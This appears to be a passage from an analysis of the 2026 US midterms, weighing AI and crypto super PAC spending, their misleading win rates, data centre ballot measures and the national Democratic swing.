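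White's account of individual races allows a rough total for AI groups alone. They spent about $6.2 million supporting five candidates who lost (Graham, Rogers, Collins, Hinson and Marshall) and about $1.2 million opposing two who lost (Evans and Buckhout). By this count, 84% of the AI money in contested general election races was on the losing side, compared with 73% for the two industries together. The Graham figure includes spending on her runoff, which makes the AI groups' November record look somewhat worse than it was.

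The total also leaves out Tomorrow Together, the partisan group that favours AI regulation. It had announced $2.5 million in ads against Marshall and Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, and both lost. Including that sum would lower the losing share to about 62%. Tomorrow Together would also rank among the most successful AI groups of the autumn, because it attacked Republican senators in a year when many of them lost.

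In these general election races, Leading the Future and conservative AI groups spent money on the losing side, while groups that wanted stronger rules spent on the winning side. This doesn't show that voters rejected one side of the AI debate, because the spending also split by party. The first set of groups supported Republicans in all five races, and the second attacked Republicans in every race it entered. A swing to the Democrats would have produced the same result even if no voter had thought about AI.

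Coverage of "AI money" also tends to obscure how much of it came from the industry's opponents. Gil cites a Transformer count of $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs, of which only about $28 million came from groups seeking fewer rules. In White's tracker, the Leading the Future network accounts for more than that, but still less than half of the $79 million total. A headline saying the AI industry wasted $79 million would therefore count its opponents' spending among its losses.

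Leading the Future's own general election spending was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED article that Stan summarises. The figure had been $7.4 million on October 26, so spending did not rise sharply in the final week. WIRED concluded that the network had not really affected the midterms. White judged the two industries more harshly, saying they "got clobbered" in the competitive races. Both judgments can be true of Leading the Future, because it stayed out of most races where it could have made a difference and lost the main one it entered.

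### Why a high win rate says little

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses the crypto super PAC Fairshake to show how a political group can lose its most important races and still report that nearly all of its candidates won. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White's tracker groups almost the same races by how close they were.

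| How to count Fairshake's record | Result |
|---|---|
| All races, by the group's own count | 86 of 93 won (92%) |
| Races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 won (100%) |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 won (56%) |
| Competitive general election races | 1 of 4 won (25%) |
| Money | About half of $154.5 million backed losers |

These figures all describe the same campaign. The 92% win rate is high because Fairshake's candidates were expected to win about four-fifths of their races. A group could raise its win rate further by backing candidates in additional safe seats, at perhaps $150,000 each, without changing the outcome of any election.

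Candidates' odds of winning can be used to estimate how well such a group would do if its money had no effect. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. White found that 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and that 32 (82%), including those 27, had at least a 75% chance. Taking the lowest odds in each range gives about 28 expected wins from those 32. If the other seven had even odds, the expected total would be between 31 and 32, a win rate of about 81%. Most of the real odds were better than these minimums, so the group should have expected a higher win rate than that even if its money had no effect.

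Even in the primaries, where these groups did best, their success rate is lower when measured by money rather than by candidates. White's *Election results* compares the crypto and AI groups' primary spending with the outcomes in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money was on the winning side because the losses were more expensive. Alex Bores's defeat in New York was one of these expensive losses for Public First.

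Leading the Future's autumn campaign followed the same pattern. A network that spent $250,000 in each of 30 safe seats and $5 million in one close race, which it lost, could report a 97% win rate even though 40% of its money backed the loser. These figures are hypothetical, but they are not far from what Leading the Future spent.

A candidate who was already expected to win can still become a useful ally, and that may be all the network wanted. But its win rate can't show that its spending elected anybody. That would take evidence that its candidates did better than forecasters expected before it spent money on them, or better than similar candidates it didn't fund.

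### Candidates who ran against data centres

Like Andrews, Democrats in Texas made data centres a campaign issue, and they did so "all the way down the ballot", according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, who won the Senate race, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which the research group Good Jobs First said cost close to $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The new agriculture commissioner, the first Democrat to win that office in 40 years, had promised to support communities fighting data centre projects.

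These candidates campaigned more on public money and local control than on AI. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed that officials closing schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers". Voters could object to that without having an opinion about AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption", and that data centres fitted both complaints because their builders got tax breaks while other people's bills went up.

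Newsweek's scorecard of Congress suggests another reason why Democrats chose to campaign on data centres. It rated every member from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. The average Democrat and the average Republican had similar scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so a Democrat who attacked a Republican over AI safety would often have been attacking someone with similar views. The parties differed only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Trump made the difference clearer in August by posting that only communities that wanted to end up "backwards and poor" should refuse data centres.

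Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres, according to Newsweek. That is nearly twice what all AI super PACs spent on House and Senate candidates in the whole cycle, including the primaries. Leading the Future was therefore never the main source of what voters heard about AI in the autumn. Most of its ads avoided the subject, and its $10 million would have had little effect against spending on that scale.

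In a commentary listed in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the group Evitable, argued that the midterms weren't really about data centres and that voters wanted a pause on AI itself. Many Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. But Andrews and Hinojosa called for a much narrower pause, on building data centres, so their victories don't show how a candidate who wanted to halt AI development would have done.

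### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Voters had a more direct say on data centres in local ballot measures. Data centres lost 40 of 41 measures in 10 states, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) also quotes a Bloomberg headline reporting that only one town had voted in favour.

The measures varied in strength. Ohio had 21 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Piqua, Granville and three other Ohio communities banned data centres of any size, while Defiance and three others banned only those that would draw over 25 megawatts. Illinois had seven measures, some of them advisory questions that tell officials what residents think but don't bind them. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 data centres in operation,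 so many of these voters already lived near them.

Voters opposed data centres for mostly practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over these problems for years before the subject reached national politics.

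These votes are better evidence of public opinion on data centres than the Senate results, because voters were deciding on nothing else. A lifelong Republican could vote for a ban without helping a Democrat. Persily saw little partisan difference in the places that passed restrictions, so the results are hard to explain as a side effect of the Democratic wave. They are also consistent with a Bowling Green State University poll, cited by Trapnell, in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

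But the 41 places were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way. A town is more likely to hold such a vote when a developer has proposed something nearby and enough residents are angry about it, and more than two-thirds of the measures were in two states. The result does show that opponents usually win where they have organised.

### How much the national swing explains

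*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. A party losing seats on that scale will lose many of the races where AI groups happened to support it.

Comparing South Carolina with other states is a rough test of whether AI money hurt Graham. Trump carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so Andrews's 4.4-point win was a swing of about 22 points toward the Democrats. The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from a group that recruits Democratic candidates, reports that Adam Hamilton outperformed the 2024 result by 21.0 points in Kansas and Talarico by 25.5 points in Texas. AI groups had spent $81,000 for the Republican in Kansas, and White's account of the Texas race lists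 no AI money. Democrats gained about as much ground in those states as in South Carolina, where AI groups had spent $4.8 million and Andrews had made the spending a campaign issue.

This comparison is imperfect because The Bench chose its own best results. The average Democrat gained less, so South Carolina's swing may also have been unusually large. Something about Graham, who had never won a general election for the seat, could explain a large swing just as well as data centres could. Still, if AI money hurt candidates as much as some advocates said, there should be some sign of an extra penalty for Graham, and there is no obvious one.

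Other kinds of big money also lost. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost their own races. In Maine, an AI group spent $810,000 on Collins, about 2% of the combined spending by the group, the Senate Leadership Fund and Musk's America PAC. The share in Michigan was about the same. The AI group's contribution is unlikely to explain those defeats, since the other 98% of the spending failed too.

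*Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the result to voters rejecting Trump's agenda, which the war with Iran and rising costs had undermined. This is enough to explain a large swing and fits what voters had told pollsters all year, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for AI.

Newsweek tried to show such a role with its scorecard. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores, and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the likeliest to lose. The missing number is how many House Republicans had booster scores in the first place. If it was around 87%, then 13 out of 15 is exactly what chance would produce. Incumbents who lose also tend to come from marginal districts, so a fair comparison would set boosters against sceptics in similarly marginal seats. (The article's Senate figure has a simpler problem: it describes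 two out of five as 60%.)

There is a stronger case that data centres influenced the results than that AI money did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped fuel the Democratic victories. Campaigns spent $140 million on the subject, which suggests they thought it was useful, and candidates in very different states had settled on the same message. But because they used it almost everywhere, comparing states can't easily separate its effect from that of prices, the war or Trump. A better test would compare neighbouring counties with and without a proposed data centre to see whether Republicans lost more ground where one was proposed. In July, Axios wrote that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone", and the November results gave little reason to revise that assessment.

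*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaigns from its role in voters' decisions. AI was clearly important in the campaigns, since parties, super PACs and candidates all spent large sums on it, but how many votes it changed is much less certain.

### How the two sides read the night

Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The network's own record was weaker. It had opposed Evans, who lost, but Singer and Marques also lost after it spent more than $1.8 million supporting them, and Bores, whom it spent by far the most to support, never reached the general election. The statement makes more sense as a claim about the next Congress than about the network's success in influencing who was elected to it.

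It may be too strong even as a claim about Congress. Democratic majorities can investigate AI companies and block the president's nominees. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Stanciuc. But before the election, Newsweek scored the two parties' average views on AI regulation as similar, so a change of majority may affect data centre subsidies more than the rules for AI models.

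The industry's supporters could point to a long list of winners. White found that crypto and AI super PACs had won all the races they were certain to win, but that the industries' statements gave no indication of the scale of their other losses. Leading the Future had said it was building a group of long-term allies, and its wins in safe seats give that claim some support. The South Carolina result doesn't refute it, because one senator would be only part of such a group.

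The network's unspent money is the clearest sign of what it can do in 2028. Stan reported that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, a little more than half of what it had spent on candidates during the cycle. That is enough to start early in a few primaries, but a national campaign would need new donors, or earlier donors who had changed their minds again.
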